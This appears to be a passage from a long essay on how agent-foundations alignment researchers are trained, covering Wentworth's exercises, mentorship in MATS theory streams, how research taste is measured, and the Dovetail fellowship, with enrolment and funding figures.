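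A later group began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which holds that any continuous function from a closed disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Rotating the disc leaves its centre in place, and shrinking the disc towards a point inside it leaves that point in place. A learner who pictures these examples can then imagine cutting a hole in the middle of the disc and see that rotating the remaining ring moves every point. The theorem must therefore depend on the disc having no hole, which a reader who only followed the symbols could easily miss.

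Framing works in the opposite direction, from a concept to its examples. Wentworth might ask a learner for three examples of stable equilibrium unlike any they have thought of as equilibria before, and then ask what is interesting about each one when it is viewed that way. He also uses the exercise with addition, information channels, competition and agents. It is meant to build the habit of noticing when a piece of mathematics applies to a situation that doesn't look mathematical. He thinks failing to notice this is usually the main obstacle to using mathematics in real life. Looking for unusual examples also forces learners to decide which parts of a concept are essential. The exercise gets harder as they improve, because they have to look further for examples they don't already know.

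Framing probably comes closest to teaching the skill that Kwa never picked up from Soares, which is finding an intuition worth examining. It doesn't teach people to judge which of the resulting ideas deserve six months of work.

### From an intuition to a conjecture

In the conjecture workshop, one person starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical claim, while the other facilitates. The exercise trains the habit of asking exactly what an intuition means. Wentworth credits the underlying idea to Soares, who told him that this step of theoretical work involves at most two people, the second helping the first express the idea. Wentworth worked out the details himself and hadn't asked whether Soares would endorse them.

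At minimum, a facilitator serves the same purpose as the rubber duck that programmers explain their problems to. A better one asks for examples, summarises, and restates the argument. Wentworth says facilitators mustn't suggest solutions, point out ways the idea could fail, or add ideas of their own, because someone with a vague intuition can easily adopt a clearer idea and lose the original, which may have been better. In earlier versions of the workshop, he also told people not to care whether the claim was true, since the aim was only to make it precise enough for someone to prove or disprove.

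The pair goes through five loose steps. They tell a concrete story, make a claim about it, state the claim in general terms, give each part a formal definition, and finally "wiggle" the example to see whether the maths allows the same changes as the intuition does. In Wentworth's own illustration, ten people who could be doing anything that night will end up at a party in one room only if their invitations all give the same time and place. The general claim is that a system can steer the world into a small set of outcomes only if its actions point in a consistent direction.

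In a later course, learners read a post by Andrew Critch, who argues that utility theory needs the concept of an agent's boundary, and then tried to define it. In an invented example of how the five steps could go, the story is about a bacterium in a drop of water, where sugar affects the chemistry inside the bacterium only by getting through its membrane. The concrete claim is that anyone who wants to change the inside has to act through the membrane. In general terms, an agent's boundary is whatever the outside world must go through to affect the inside.

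The facilitator now asks what kind of thing each of these is. Let i(t), b(t) and e(t) be the states of the inside, the boundary and the environment at time step t. Then b is a boundary if there is a fixed function f such that

i(t + 1) = f(i(t), b(t)).

The environment doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the inside only by first changing the boundary. This is a definition, and the pair still needs a result that follows from it. Suppose the boundary can be in only n states. The conjecture is that, from a known starting state, events outside over T steps can lead to at most n^T different states inside.

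The proof applies f repeatedly to show that the inside's final state depends only on its starting state and the T boundary states along the way. There are at most n^T sequences of those boundary states. For example, if a membrane is either open or closed, an outsider can choose among at most 1,024 final states in ten steps, whatever their strategy.

Then the pair varies the example. A real bacterium takes in molecules and grows, so the matter that counts as "inside" keeps changing, but the formula assumes a fixed division of the world. The formula also counts some things as agents that aren't, such as a stone in a sealed box. The proof revealed neither fault, and both send the pair back to the first step.

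In a research sprint, Wentworth also had all the teams of summer participants try to formalise the same argument about why neural networks might learn compact representations of their training data. A network that stores the data compactly uses fewer of its weights, so the others can vary without making its answers worse. Such solutions should take up more room in the space of possible weights, so training should be more likely to find them.

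*Broad Basins and Data Compression* describes one team's eight days on this assignment. The team measured the room around a solution by counting the directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the error. It trained very small networks, 150 times for each setting, on a logic problem with four data points. The team expected training to land most often on the solutions with the most free directions, but training usually found ones with slightly fewer. The team had several possible explanations but couldn't yet choose between them, and thought that probably none of its progress was new to specialists. Another team on the same assignment concluded that it had tested a stand-in for its theory using a stand-in for its prediction, and didn't know what to do next.

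Both teams took about a week to turn a vague argument into something they could check, which is respectable for beginners. But Wentworth had picked the argument, so the sprint is better evidence about their skill than about their taste in problems.

### Six weeks online

Wentworth taught a longer course in late 2022, which a participant called Rohan described day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour and occasionally for two, for a total of roughly 24 hours. The learners spent much of this time working with each other, so they had fewer hours of live conversation with Wentworth.

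Rohan did best in the weeks on writing and theory. He hadn't thought of trying to define boundaries before, but the task felt tractable to him. None of the learners believed they had found a fully satisfactory definition. He liked an exercise in which a partner reads a draft and describes what it makes them picture, because it showed him what he was explaining badly. He also planned to repeat an exercise Wentworth took from Soares, in which you write down everything you know about alignment or agency in one long document.

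Other exercises assumed knowledge that Rohan didn't have. On the first day, participants had to find things they disagreed about in alignment, and he noticed that he had few views of his own to disagree from. In another exercise, they imagined a computer that finishes any program almost instantly, and had to come up with a program for it that would, for instance, find the goals inside a neural network. This was meant to reveal which obstacles remain when computing power is unlimited, but Rohan couldn't think of how to begin. In the experiment week, he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and was supposed to analyse how its error changed as its weights did, but he didn't get far with the analysis or with interpreting the results. In the writing week, he studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but never finished his explanation of them.

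Rohan found the conjecture workshop exciting, but he couldn't quickly come up with a suitable conjecture and practised on a statement that made little sense. Wentworth replied that this was the one workshop he had really got wrong, and that he should have stressed that a conjecture needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive. He said many people in the group had made an intuitive concept precise without claiming anything about it. He had run the workshop before with people selected differently, who had needed different help.

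That mistake is a good example of tacit knowledge getting lost in written instructions. In the five steps in *MATS Models*, the reader has to work out what the claim formally says, which is enough of a hint for someone who already knows what a theorem looks like. Wentworth found out what the instructions were missing only by watching people fail.

He also agreed that many exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. Another participant had struggled with the same exercises as Rohan. Wentworth later recorded lectures on applied linear algebra, partly in response to the confusion in the experiment week, but they came too late for this group.

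Learners got a little feedback on their own choice of problem. In the last week they answered questions about which problems in the field matter most, used the answers to make plans, and presented the plans to Wentworth in one session. Rohan thought the session would have helped more if his plan had been more concrete, and that he benefited mostly from hearing what Wentworth happened to find interesting. He added that people could get this from reading Wentworth's posts. That is some evidence that research taste can be passed on without conversation, though a beginner like Rohan may not notice what the posts leave out.

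### The game tree

The exercise most directly about choosing problems is the game tree of alignment. Learners list proposals for making AI safe, then write under each one how it would fail, how to patch the failure, how the patch would fail, and so on. Chess players analyse moves and replies in the same way, but here the opponent is nature. When the tree becomes too large to manage, learners look for failures that appear on many branches. The exercise trains them to look for flaws in their own plans and notice which obstacles recur.

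One filled-in *Alignment Game Tree* includes a proposal to have one model learn human values from the world and use what it learned to train a second. The objections listed below it are that it is unclear how anyone would know whether the first model had learned correctly, and that the second might not still behave well with superhuman intelligence. Both objections apply to many other proposals, so a learner who keeps running into them has found problems worth working on.

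About fifteen people built such a tree in one shared document in summer 2022. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

Wentworth uses the exercise because he thinks most newcomers waste years. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, a September 2022 post, he guesses that 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some way of training an AI to help align AI. He estimates that a typical newcomer takes about five years to get from a bad first idea to something plausibly useful, and says he started with a bad idea himself. His "very tentative and subjective" impression was that the summer programme saved the median participant about three of those years.

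### Judgement or the teacher's opinions

Wentworth's best argument that the game tree teaches judgement is that he, Scott Garrabrant and the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano came by very different paths to essentially the same problem. The problem, which they call ontology identification, is how to find the things people care about inside an AI system's own way of representing the world. Christiano reached it within months of adopting a similar method of proposing plans and breaking them, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. This suggests that the method leads researchers towards a particular problem. The evidence is weaker because the three belong to the same small community, where a shared mistake could also make people converge.

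The estimate of three years saved has a worse problem. Wentworth based it on how good the participants' project ideas seemed to him, so learners who had merely absorbed his opinions would have done well by this measure.

The preparation for the exercise also favoured Wentworth's opinions. Before the second game tree in the later course, he pointed participants to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, and to his own posts on why popular proposals fail. He asked them to look for whatever most directly challenged the strategies they liked. That's a sensible way to learn the known objections, and Rohan found that playing the game quickly requires already knowing them. But the obstacles that recur across the tree will tend to be the ones Yudkowsky and Wentworth think are important. The instructions also asked for breadth over depth, so the players had little time to check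 whether an objection was any good.

Several readers of the September post worried about this. Radford Neal pointed out that progress might depend on someone noticing a flaw in the standard objection to an old idea, and that a newcomer used to hearing a mentor dismiss ideas is less likely to notice it. He thought an objection was easier to question in a paper than in conversation with a mentor. Evan Hubinger disagreed that the common first ideas were bad. He saw training AI systems to help with alignment as a set of reasonable research topics, though nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. Quintin Pope thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons.

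Wentworth answered that he gives his learners very little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He recommends playing the game with peers, so that people learn to look for holes in their own plans. He also defended the quick dismissals. He said newcomers often reply to an objection by saying that the particular failure is unlikely, when it is one example of a whole class of failures. He is very confident that a new domain will produce surprises, so he considers a plan that breaks at the first surprise a bad one, even if each individual surprise is improbable. Learners can apply this reasoning to plans Wentworth has never seen.

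Wentworth made an exception to his rule about feedback in an exercise called "train a shoulder John". For two days, participants practised predicting what he would say about a plan, and on a third day they did the same for Yudkowsky. Neel Nanda's advice to guess a mentor's answer before asking is similar. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the name to keep his views separate from the learners' own. When he disagreed with one participant, the participant would say they had already predicted the objection with their model of John, so they evidently held a different opinion from his. Wentworth conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence that the participant also thought in different concepts.

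The game tree seems to teach criticism well, but it is poor at revealing when the criticism is wrong. Wentworth's view of AI-assisted alignment has not prevailed so far, at least in funding, since Resolution's grant supports work that relies partly on automating research. The grant doesn't show that AI-assisted alignment will succeed, but a learner who dropped the idea in 2022 because of the game tree was following one side of an unsettled dispute.

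### After the course

Thomas Larsen worked under Wentworth in summer 2022 and then under Soares, on the team that Kwa described. According to MATS, he continued his research at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Larsen says that before MATS he was studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the maths and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. He thinks the programme more than tripled his learning speed and that afterwards he could focus on the most important parts of the problem.

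He says his research taste improved, but his account appears on a page that recruits applicants, and he can't separate Wentworth's influence from Soares's. He also left agent foundations. He may well have chosen better problems by leaving, but in that case the field's theorists are not the best people to judge his choices.

Wentworth wrote in *MATS Models* that he had no idea how often people should repeat the exercises or whether the skills last. He knew only that participants reported getting a lot out of doing them once. The exercise on designing fast experiments relied heavily on his telling each group whether it had found a way of looking at a system or only a question to ask about it, so he hadn't managed to write that skill down. He also warned that the shoulder John exercise was demanding and that most groups shouldn't copy it.

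Wentworth thought he would need "more like a year" to produce researchers with skills like his own. The extra time would go on a lot of technical study and on practice with very hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several famous ones, including the Collatz conjecture and fast factorisation of large numbers, and he insists that learners must be trying to solve the problem outright. They will probably fail, but the attempt is supposed to teach them what to do when the standard methods don't work. They would get much more feedback from the easier problems that Kwa recommends.

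A reader suggested in 2022 that improving the training might be worth more than Wentworth's own research. He disagreed, but planned to expand the training for the next round of MATS and hoped to hand most of the work to other people. By the end of 2025 he was focused on his research. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his work, is about natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world suit any mind that has to predict it. His example is a gas in a box, where collisions soon wipe out everything useful for prediction except a few quantities such as the energy and the number of molecules. A March 2026 post on the philosophy of science for agent foundations still links to the exercises.

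In the new plan, Wentworth still argues, as he did in 2022, that brute-force trial and error rarely works until theory has narrowed the possibilities. He accepts that people will have to hand some of the work to AI if time is short, but he expects human understanding to remain the main limit because somebody has to tell real progress from slop. One reader, who hadn't followed the research closely since mid-2024, thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, and recommended first studying many particular words and concepts in detail.

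## One-to-one mentorship in MATS theory streams

Wentworth's exercises were unusual for MATS. Most mentors there agree on a research project with each participant and then discuss it with them for about an hour a week. This is closer to an ordinary apprenticeship, and a theorist can offer it without preparing a course.

### How a stream works

Applicants first choose one or more of seven tracks, including theory. Those who advance choose streams, some of which add interviews, work tests or writing samples, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Mentors used to review their own applicants from the start. MATS first reviewed applications centrally for the summer 2026 cohort, as *Where do MATS alumni go?* explains.

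In winter 2023–24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and some mentors set hard questions. David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they preferred it. Such a system combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance, like a room where a thermostat switches the heating on and off while the weather varies. Several definitions are acceptable, so the question tests judgement about definitions, which is a large part of taste in theoretical work.

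The main programme is full-time and lasts ten to twelve weeks. The twelve-week summer 2026 programme had MATS's largest cohort, with 120 participants and 100 mentors. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks. Participants can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck. Participants traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS (2026) offered autumn participants housing, meals, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, though theorists who work with pen and paper need little computing.

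About two weeks after the main programme, participants can start a funded extension of six to twelve months, again with a mentor. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants to the extension. The extension is especially important for theorists. Barnett needed about nine months to understand what Soares wanted from his team at MIRI, and a participant who does both parts of MATS gets nine to fifteen months. But mentors met participants less often during the extension, at least in 2024.

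### One stream in 56

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams for winter 2027. Six are in the theory track, and four of those are also in the empirical track. Only one of the 56, run by the independent researcher Richard Ngo, works on agent foundations. Abram Demski, who offered a stream for summer 2026, isn't on the winter list.

The proportion was about the same in 2025. MATS had 57 mentors and 98 participants that summer (MATS, 2025). Ngo supervised two of the projects, and Michael Dennis supervised one that would let AI planners follow a range of decision theories. A generous count is therefore two agent foundations mentors out of 57. In winter 2026, 6 of the 54 symposium posters were about agency (MATS, 2026), but that category is broader than agent foundations. It included a project that looked for contradictions in the written reasoning of language models.

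MATS has no general shortage of people who want to mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer, about twice as many as took part. In 2024, MATS considered whether an agenda could change the field's paradigm if needed, and it gave less priority to mentors who could already recruit through universities. Neither criterion should count against agent foundations. But MATS also considered how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts thought of it, and agent foundations may have done worse on those criteria after MIRI's leaders lost hope in it.

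A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone is left to ask. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors also said taking on another participant would slow their own projects. With so few active researchers, the field has few hours to divide between teaching and research.

### Thirty-six hours with Demski

Each week, Demski meets each participant alone for an hour and holds a two-hour group meeting, which outside collaborators may also attend. MATS's *Abram Demski* gives this as the default, but participants can agree on something else. On this schedule, each participant gets 36 hours of meetings over twelve weeks, 12 of them one-to-one, or 30 hours over ten weeks. For comparison, participants in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three.

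Kwa's team at MIRI averaged a similar amount of time per week with Soares, but it came in one burst every six weeks. Demski's regular meetings are closer to what Kwa had wanted. The outside collaborators are useful too, because learners can hear an experienced person disagree with their mentor.

Demski's profile lists his location as Grand Rapids, while most participants work in Berkeley, so presumably many of these conversations happen by video. Learners would then miss what a mentor says informally between meetings. The theory stream at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, offers more of this informal contact. Its participants work in ARC's offices and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

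Demski tells participants where his research stands, asks what interests them, and aims to settle on a topic by week two. Most MATS projects start in a similar way, according to *Applying to MATS*. A participant therefore gets about two hours alone with him, plus four in the group, before choosing a topic. Some mentors allow much longer. In early 2026, Team Shard, an empirical stream, spent about five of its twelve weeks running small experiments and looking for a project its members were excited about.

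Someone who settles on a topic early still has many decisions to make that call for taste. Someone working on the chess problem in Demski's theorem, for example, would have to decide whether to weaken the assumption, replace it, or look for a setting that doesn't need it. They could bring each attempt to Demski within a week. If they follow Neel Nanda's advice and predict Demski's verdict first, twelve private meetings give them at least twelve chances to find out where their judgement differs from his.

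### Philosophical skill times mathematical skill

Demski says a participant's fit with his stream is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A philosopher with almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit, but would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. A mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see "what assumptions and theorems are useful/interesting". This ability is research taste, which Demski again treats as a philosophical skill.

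Because the two skills are multiplied, improving the weaker one raises a person's fit the most. On an invented scale, someone who scores 8 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy has a fit of 16. Another point of mathematics raises this to 18, but another point of philosophy raises it to 24. The strong mathematicians who tend to apply for theory work should therefore gain most from training in philosophy, which is the hardest part to write down. The rule also implies that philosophy is worth little without mathematics, since someone who can't follow a proof can't tell when it relies too heavily on an assumption.

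Demski's essential requirements are the ability to read and write proofs and some fluency with probability and expected utility. He would also like applicants to know updateless decision theory and, less importantly, logical induction. The essential requirements are easier to check than philosophical skill, which he has to judge for himself. Selecting for that skill makes his own teaching as hard to assess as MIRI's.

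### Ngo leaves the topic open

Ngo previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, and now studies intelligence as something that arises among many interacting agents. He gives participants much more freedom than Demski does. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, his only constraint is that they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. He talks through project ideas with them, then meets each participant for one or two hours a week over twelve weeks. He requires no particular qualifications, but likes applicants who have written great blog posts and says the best applicants probably have something interesting to say about his work.

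One recent project in his stream extends results on Löbian cooperation to agents that reason with probabilities. In the original results, two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs can find it, so both cooperate and P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional, so P is provable by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that made Payor's program reject its own copy. An agent that is only 99% sure the other will cooperate has no proof to find, so probabilistic agents need a different argument.

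Another project treats a person's past, present and future selves as players with partly conflicting interests in a game. A winter 2026 poster on "self-distrusting equilibria" may have come from this project. In such an equilibrium, an agent's distrust of itself at other times keeps it in a stable loop that makes it worse off. Demski's two-button game can trap an agent in the same way.

In summer 2025 Ngo supervised Sandy Tanwisuth, who worked on how an AI system should simplify its picture of the world. One common way is to merge situations that call for the same action. Suppose the same action is best in two situations and worth 10 in both, but the next best action is worth 9.9 in the first and 0 in the second. A system that merges them loses track of how close the first decision was. Tanwisuth proposed keeping the margin between the best two actions, so that the system could decline to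 act when the choice is too close. Ngo also supervised Su Lee, who worked on mathematical foundations for a theory of agency that applies at every scale, a topic close to Ngo's own interests.

Participants in Ngo's stream choose their own research topic, which is the choice that most needs taste, and can ask an experienced researcher what he thinks of it. But Ngo warns that he gives better mentorship on topics closer to his own research. Participants who choose a distant topic may therefore get worse feedback, and if they stay close to his research to get better feedback, Ngo has partly determined their choice.

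### Kosoy's list of problems

Vanessa Kosoy has mentored for MATS at least twice. She works on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research programme that includes the infra-Bayesianism Larsen studied. She later planned a three-month mentorship programme for two to four people, outlined in *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*. Applicants would need experience proving original theorems and would take a maths test. Participants would have weekly video calls with her and a two-week in-person workshop. She cancelled the programme for lack of funding and pointed people to the PIBBSS Fellowship, another research programme.

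Participants would have had to choose a project from Kosoy's list. Typically they would have taken an existing idea from the agenda and explained it more rigorously in a forum post, perhaps proving some basic results. She expected the projects to be about as complex as those of her MATS participants. This is a sensible way to get useful work from a mathematician in three months. It doesn't give learners much practice in choosing problems, although they do learn some taste from a list of problems an expert considers ready for work, especially if she explains why she included each one.

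Ali Cataltepe worked with Kosoy at MATS on string machines, one of the topics on the list. A string machine is a diagram of a computation, and it can build other diagrams while it runs, so it can represent a program that needs more and more memory. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, the work includes conditions that guarantee a polynomial running time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

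### How MATS has measured taste

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its 63 participants to rate their research taste at the start and end of the program. They rated how well they could "independently iterate on research direction", for example by noticing confusion or abandoning an unproductive approach. A score of 1 meant they needed significant guidance, 5 meant they noticed when they were stuck but didn't necessarily find a better direction, 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions alone, and 10 meant they could lead a research team.

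Participants' ratings of their own taste rose by an average of 1.35 points. The other gains were 1.93 for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.25 for their account of how their research would reduce risk. Mentors rated participants once, halfway through, and gave them an average of 7.2 for taste, 7.4 for depth and 6.9 for breadth.

A gain of 1.35 is a bit less than half the distance from noticing that you are stuck to finding good directions alone, which would be a lot for ten weeks. But MATS had no comparison group, and people who spend ten weeks on research probably improve somewhat without a mentor. Self-ratings also depend on the standard people have in mind. MATS suggested that some scores for depth and breadth fell because participants had realized how much they didn't know, and a similar realization about taste would make good mentoring look ineffective. Nanda's warning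 about confidence suggests that self-ratings could also overstate the gain.

The mentors' scores don't help much with this, because a single rating can't show a change and mentors were rating people they had chosen and taught. About half the symposium talks were on interpretability, so the averages may not reflect how theorists did. The question also didn't cover whether other experienced researchers thought the participant had chosen a good problem.

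MATS now also tests research taste before the programme, but only for applicants to the empirical track, who take one or two standardised assessments of taste and technical skill. Applicants to every other track, including theory, go straight to choosing streams. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the selection data, found the two parts of the taste test redundant and recommended keeping one. That suggests the test is consistent, but the two parts could also agree because both fail to measure the same aspect of taste.

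In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that research taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Interviewees said three-month projects are often too short for employers to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Mentors face the same difficulty when they try to judge whether they have passed on their taste.

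### Theorists in an empirical programme

MATS expects theory participants to finish with something concrete, such as a paper, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. It acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than empirical work and expects many participants to keep refining their results afterwards.

The milestones may still favour safe topics. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded each research plan out of 100, with 40 points for planned activities and outputs, and the grades counted towards admission to the extension. At the end of that programme, more than 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career, though the share had fallen since the start. MATS thought the decrease suggested that people had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. That focus helps someone applying to a lab, but in agent foundations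 a learner whose taste is improving may do better to change direction often.

Mentors' endorsements also counted towards the extension. MATS recognised that this can make participants reluctant to tell mentors about their problems, much as Kwa was afraid to raise objections with Soares. Participants can talk to research managers instead, who can help with planning or a difficult working relationship but would need to know the field to judge whether an assumption is too strong.

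Most of the jobs are outside theory research. The organisations MATS interviewed strongly prefer people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. Participants in the Anthropic stream often go on to long-term research jobs at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Demski and Ngo describe themselves as independent, so neither has an obvious employer to recommend a good student to.

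### What theory participants did next

The clearest success comes from Kosoy's first MATS stream, in winter 2022–23. When she recruited for the next stream in *Agent foundations track in MATS*, one participant already had a long-term position working on her agenda. She also linked to three pieces of work by the group and said the most impressive was still unpublished. At least one participant therefore stayed in theory research and found paid work, but continuing a mentor's agenda is weaker evidence of independent taste than starting a new one.

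Larsen left theory after Wentworth's stream and the year with Soares. Tanwisuth and Lee finished the main programme in August 2025, too recently to judge their choice of problems.

MATS's career figures are good for the programme as a whole. MATS (2024) surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, and found that 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. These figures don't separate theorists from other alumni, and a theorist who moved into experiments would still count as a success.

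### MATS's case for short programmes

MATS has defended its approach partly by pointing to how soon advanced AI might arrive. Since summer 2022, it has tried to have as many people working on AI safety in parallel as is prudent. It wrote that slower work, with each step building on the last, makes more sense if advanced AI is further away. If time is short, many newcomers may be able to get only twelve weeks with a mentor.

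MATS also thinks the demand for taste will grow. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work. MATS suggests that training people to set agendas may be more valuable than training them to follow agendas. One reader worried that the jobs might not appear, and MATS replied that its earlier predictions had been right in direction but were subject to change.

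In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year and the first residents starting in early 2027. MATS wants residents to be able to take risks on problems that need years of concentrated effort, and tiling fits that description. Applicants need a substantial body of work, so the residency can't replace a newcomer's first months with a mentor. But one track offers a two-year staff position to people developing an independent agenda, and a theorist who has built up enough work during the extension could apply.

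## The Dovetail fellowship: a small group under one lead researcher

The theorist Alex Altair now leads Dovetail, a small group that works only on agent foundations. After being a MIRI fellow and a MATS participant, he led a project at AI Safety Camp, an unpaid programme of about three months, to find out whether he should lead other people. In September 2024 he advertised a paid version, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

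Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics, became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. By September 2025, about twenty months later, he was leading the group with Altair. Turning newcomers into teachers this quickly is useful in a field with so few mentors, but if the field grows this way, many of its teachers will be barely ahead of their students.

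Dovetail's central question is whether a system that behaves like an agent also has the structure of one, for example a model of the world or a way of searching through plans. The conjecture is that it probably does. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. John Wentworth then wrote his own version and offered a bounty for progress, and Altair's group later wrote another. The question spread through forum posts, although Altair learned through programmes.

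### A thousand paid hours

Altair (2025) writes in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the first fellowship attracted 14 applications. He interviewed four people and accepted three. Someone from his camp project joined automatically, making four fellows. He turned down people whose maths was too weak and people too advanced for him to help. Most applicants either already belonged to the agent foundations community or seemed to be applying for everything related to AI, and he rejected those who clearly weren't interested in agent foundations.

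As at MIRI, this selection makes it harder to tell what the fellowship taught. José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in the first group, has a research taste that "has always been very theory-oriented", according to his profile on Dovetail's site. He, at least, was therefore drawn to theory before he joined.

The grant was for $60,000. By mid-February 2025 Altair had spent about $24,000 of it on the fellows, who earned $25 an hour, so they had worked roughly 1,000 hours. He also paid $2,600 for a website, $800 for graphic design, $240 for copy-editing and $200 for running a set of talks and editing the videos. He looked for contractors to write two existing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, but decided it would cost far more than it was worth.

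Altair's main finding was that bringing people up to speed takes about three months. His camp participants had spent most of their three months learning the basic ideas of AI safety and agent foundations, and the paid fellows did too. A three-month programme therefore ends about when research can begin. He extended the fellowship by four months and thought results were much more likely in that time.

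Altair had the same experience with two groups, but he taught both, so part of the delay could be due to his teaching. He says the lack of papers is "at least somewhat a skill issue on my part", and he can think of researchers who have produced similar results in three months. A thousand hours is also only about half a year of full-time work for one person, which isn't much for four beginners with four different projects.

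### Explainers, reading groups and separate projects

The fellows wrote four explainers to make other people's research easier to follow, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair encourages explainers as a way of learning, because people starting a project have to read unfamiliar papers anyway, and writing one up shows them where their understanding stops. It also gives them practice for writing up their own results. He acknowledges that a good explainer takes a long time, which the fellows might have used to find something new.

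One of these, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, explains a theorem about when an agent must have a model of its world. The writer thanks Altair, Harwood and another fellow for comments, so several people had a chance to catch mistakes. Writing an explainer probably teaches some taste, since the writer has to decide which assumptions matter and why anyone should care about the result, though not whether the problem was worth years of work.

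Other methods took almost no effort. Altair set up a chat server and invited some outside researchers, so fellows could get comments from people other than him. It became busy enough that he stopped following every conversation. The fellows also began arranging their own meetings to read papers, textbooks and Wentworth's posts on natural latents, which are part of his work on abstraction.

Altair mostly let fellows work on whatever interested them most. All four chose different projects, so they collaborated less and he found it harder to follow their work, which made him less useful to them. He now thinks some of them would have been equally happy with another topic and could have worked together. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for the fellows to follow each other's projects. He wishes he had asked them to present their work to each other a few weeks in.

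### What Altair could teach

Altair wrote that he did "very much not seem able to keep up" with four people's technical projects, even the ones he had assigned. He also wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research. In 2024 he rated his mathematics at about the level of a second-year graduate student, though he was confident in his research taste.

That confidence is hard to check. A mentor's early verdicts help only if they are right more often than the learner's own guesses, and Altair has few finished projects that could show whether his verdicts meet that standard. The fellows' anonymous feedback on him was almost entirely positive, but he gives it limited weight because he has repeatedly seen people attract funding and followers and, in his opinion, use neither well.

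Altair can still pass on a lot. He has been around the community since about 2010 and knows what to read, whom to ask and which old questions are still open. He can notice when an explanation doesn't make sense, and fellows get useful practice from explaining a project to someone who isn't following it. Altair also thinks much of his value comes from being in his mid-thirties, older than everyone he has worked with, and having seen how groups function at several companies. He can do all this without being a better mathematician than the fellows, but he has to understand a fellow's theorem to judge whether an assumption in it is too strong, and four projects were too many for him to follow that closely.

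### Ten weeks, or perhaps a year

Dovetail's next funding came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that pays for ambitious research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the group, under Harwood's name, among 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000. Another of the 15 is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy had earlier cancelled a mentorship programme for lack of money.

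Dovetail (2025) advertised a ten-week fellowship, which it would extend to a year for some people. Fellows would earn the equivalent of £36,000 a year full-time. Altair and Harwood would lead four to six people and meet them two to five times a week, mostly online. If each meeting lasted an hour, they would total 20 to 50 hours over ten weeks, compared with 30 on Abram Demski's default schedule at MATS. Dovetail also says people need about six weeks to understand how the field's concepts relate to its research problems. That is more than half of the fellowship, and being ready for research requires more than this understanding.

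Applicants got feedback on their own ideas before the fellowship began. After two interviews, Dovetail paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal, then discussed it with them for an hour. For the 2026 intake, it dropped the discussion and chose fellows after reading their proposals.

The 2026 terms were also less flexible in other ways. Dovetail (2026) raised the pay to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year, but its funding limited it to UK residents who could start by 1 June and finish by mid-August, with extensions only if it found more money. In April, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated the call to people with strong mathematical research ability, whether or not they knew anything about AI safety. Altair had chosen his first fellows partly for their attachment to the field, so the new ones may have had more to learn and less time to learn it. Dovetail also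 gave applicants one-page descriptions of possible problems, which save time but give fellows less practice in finding a problem.

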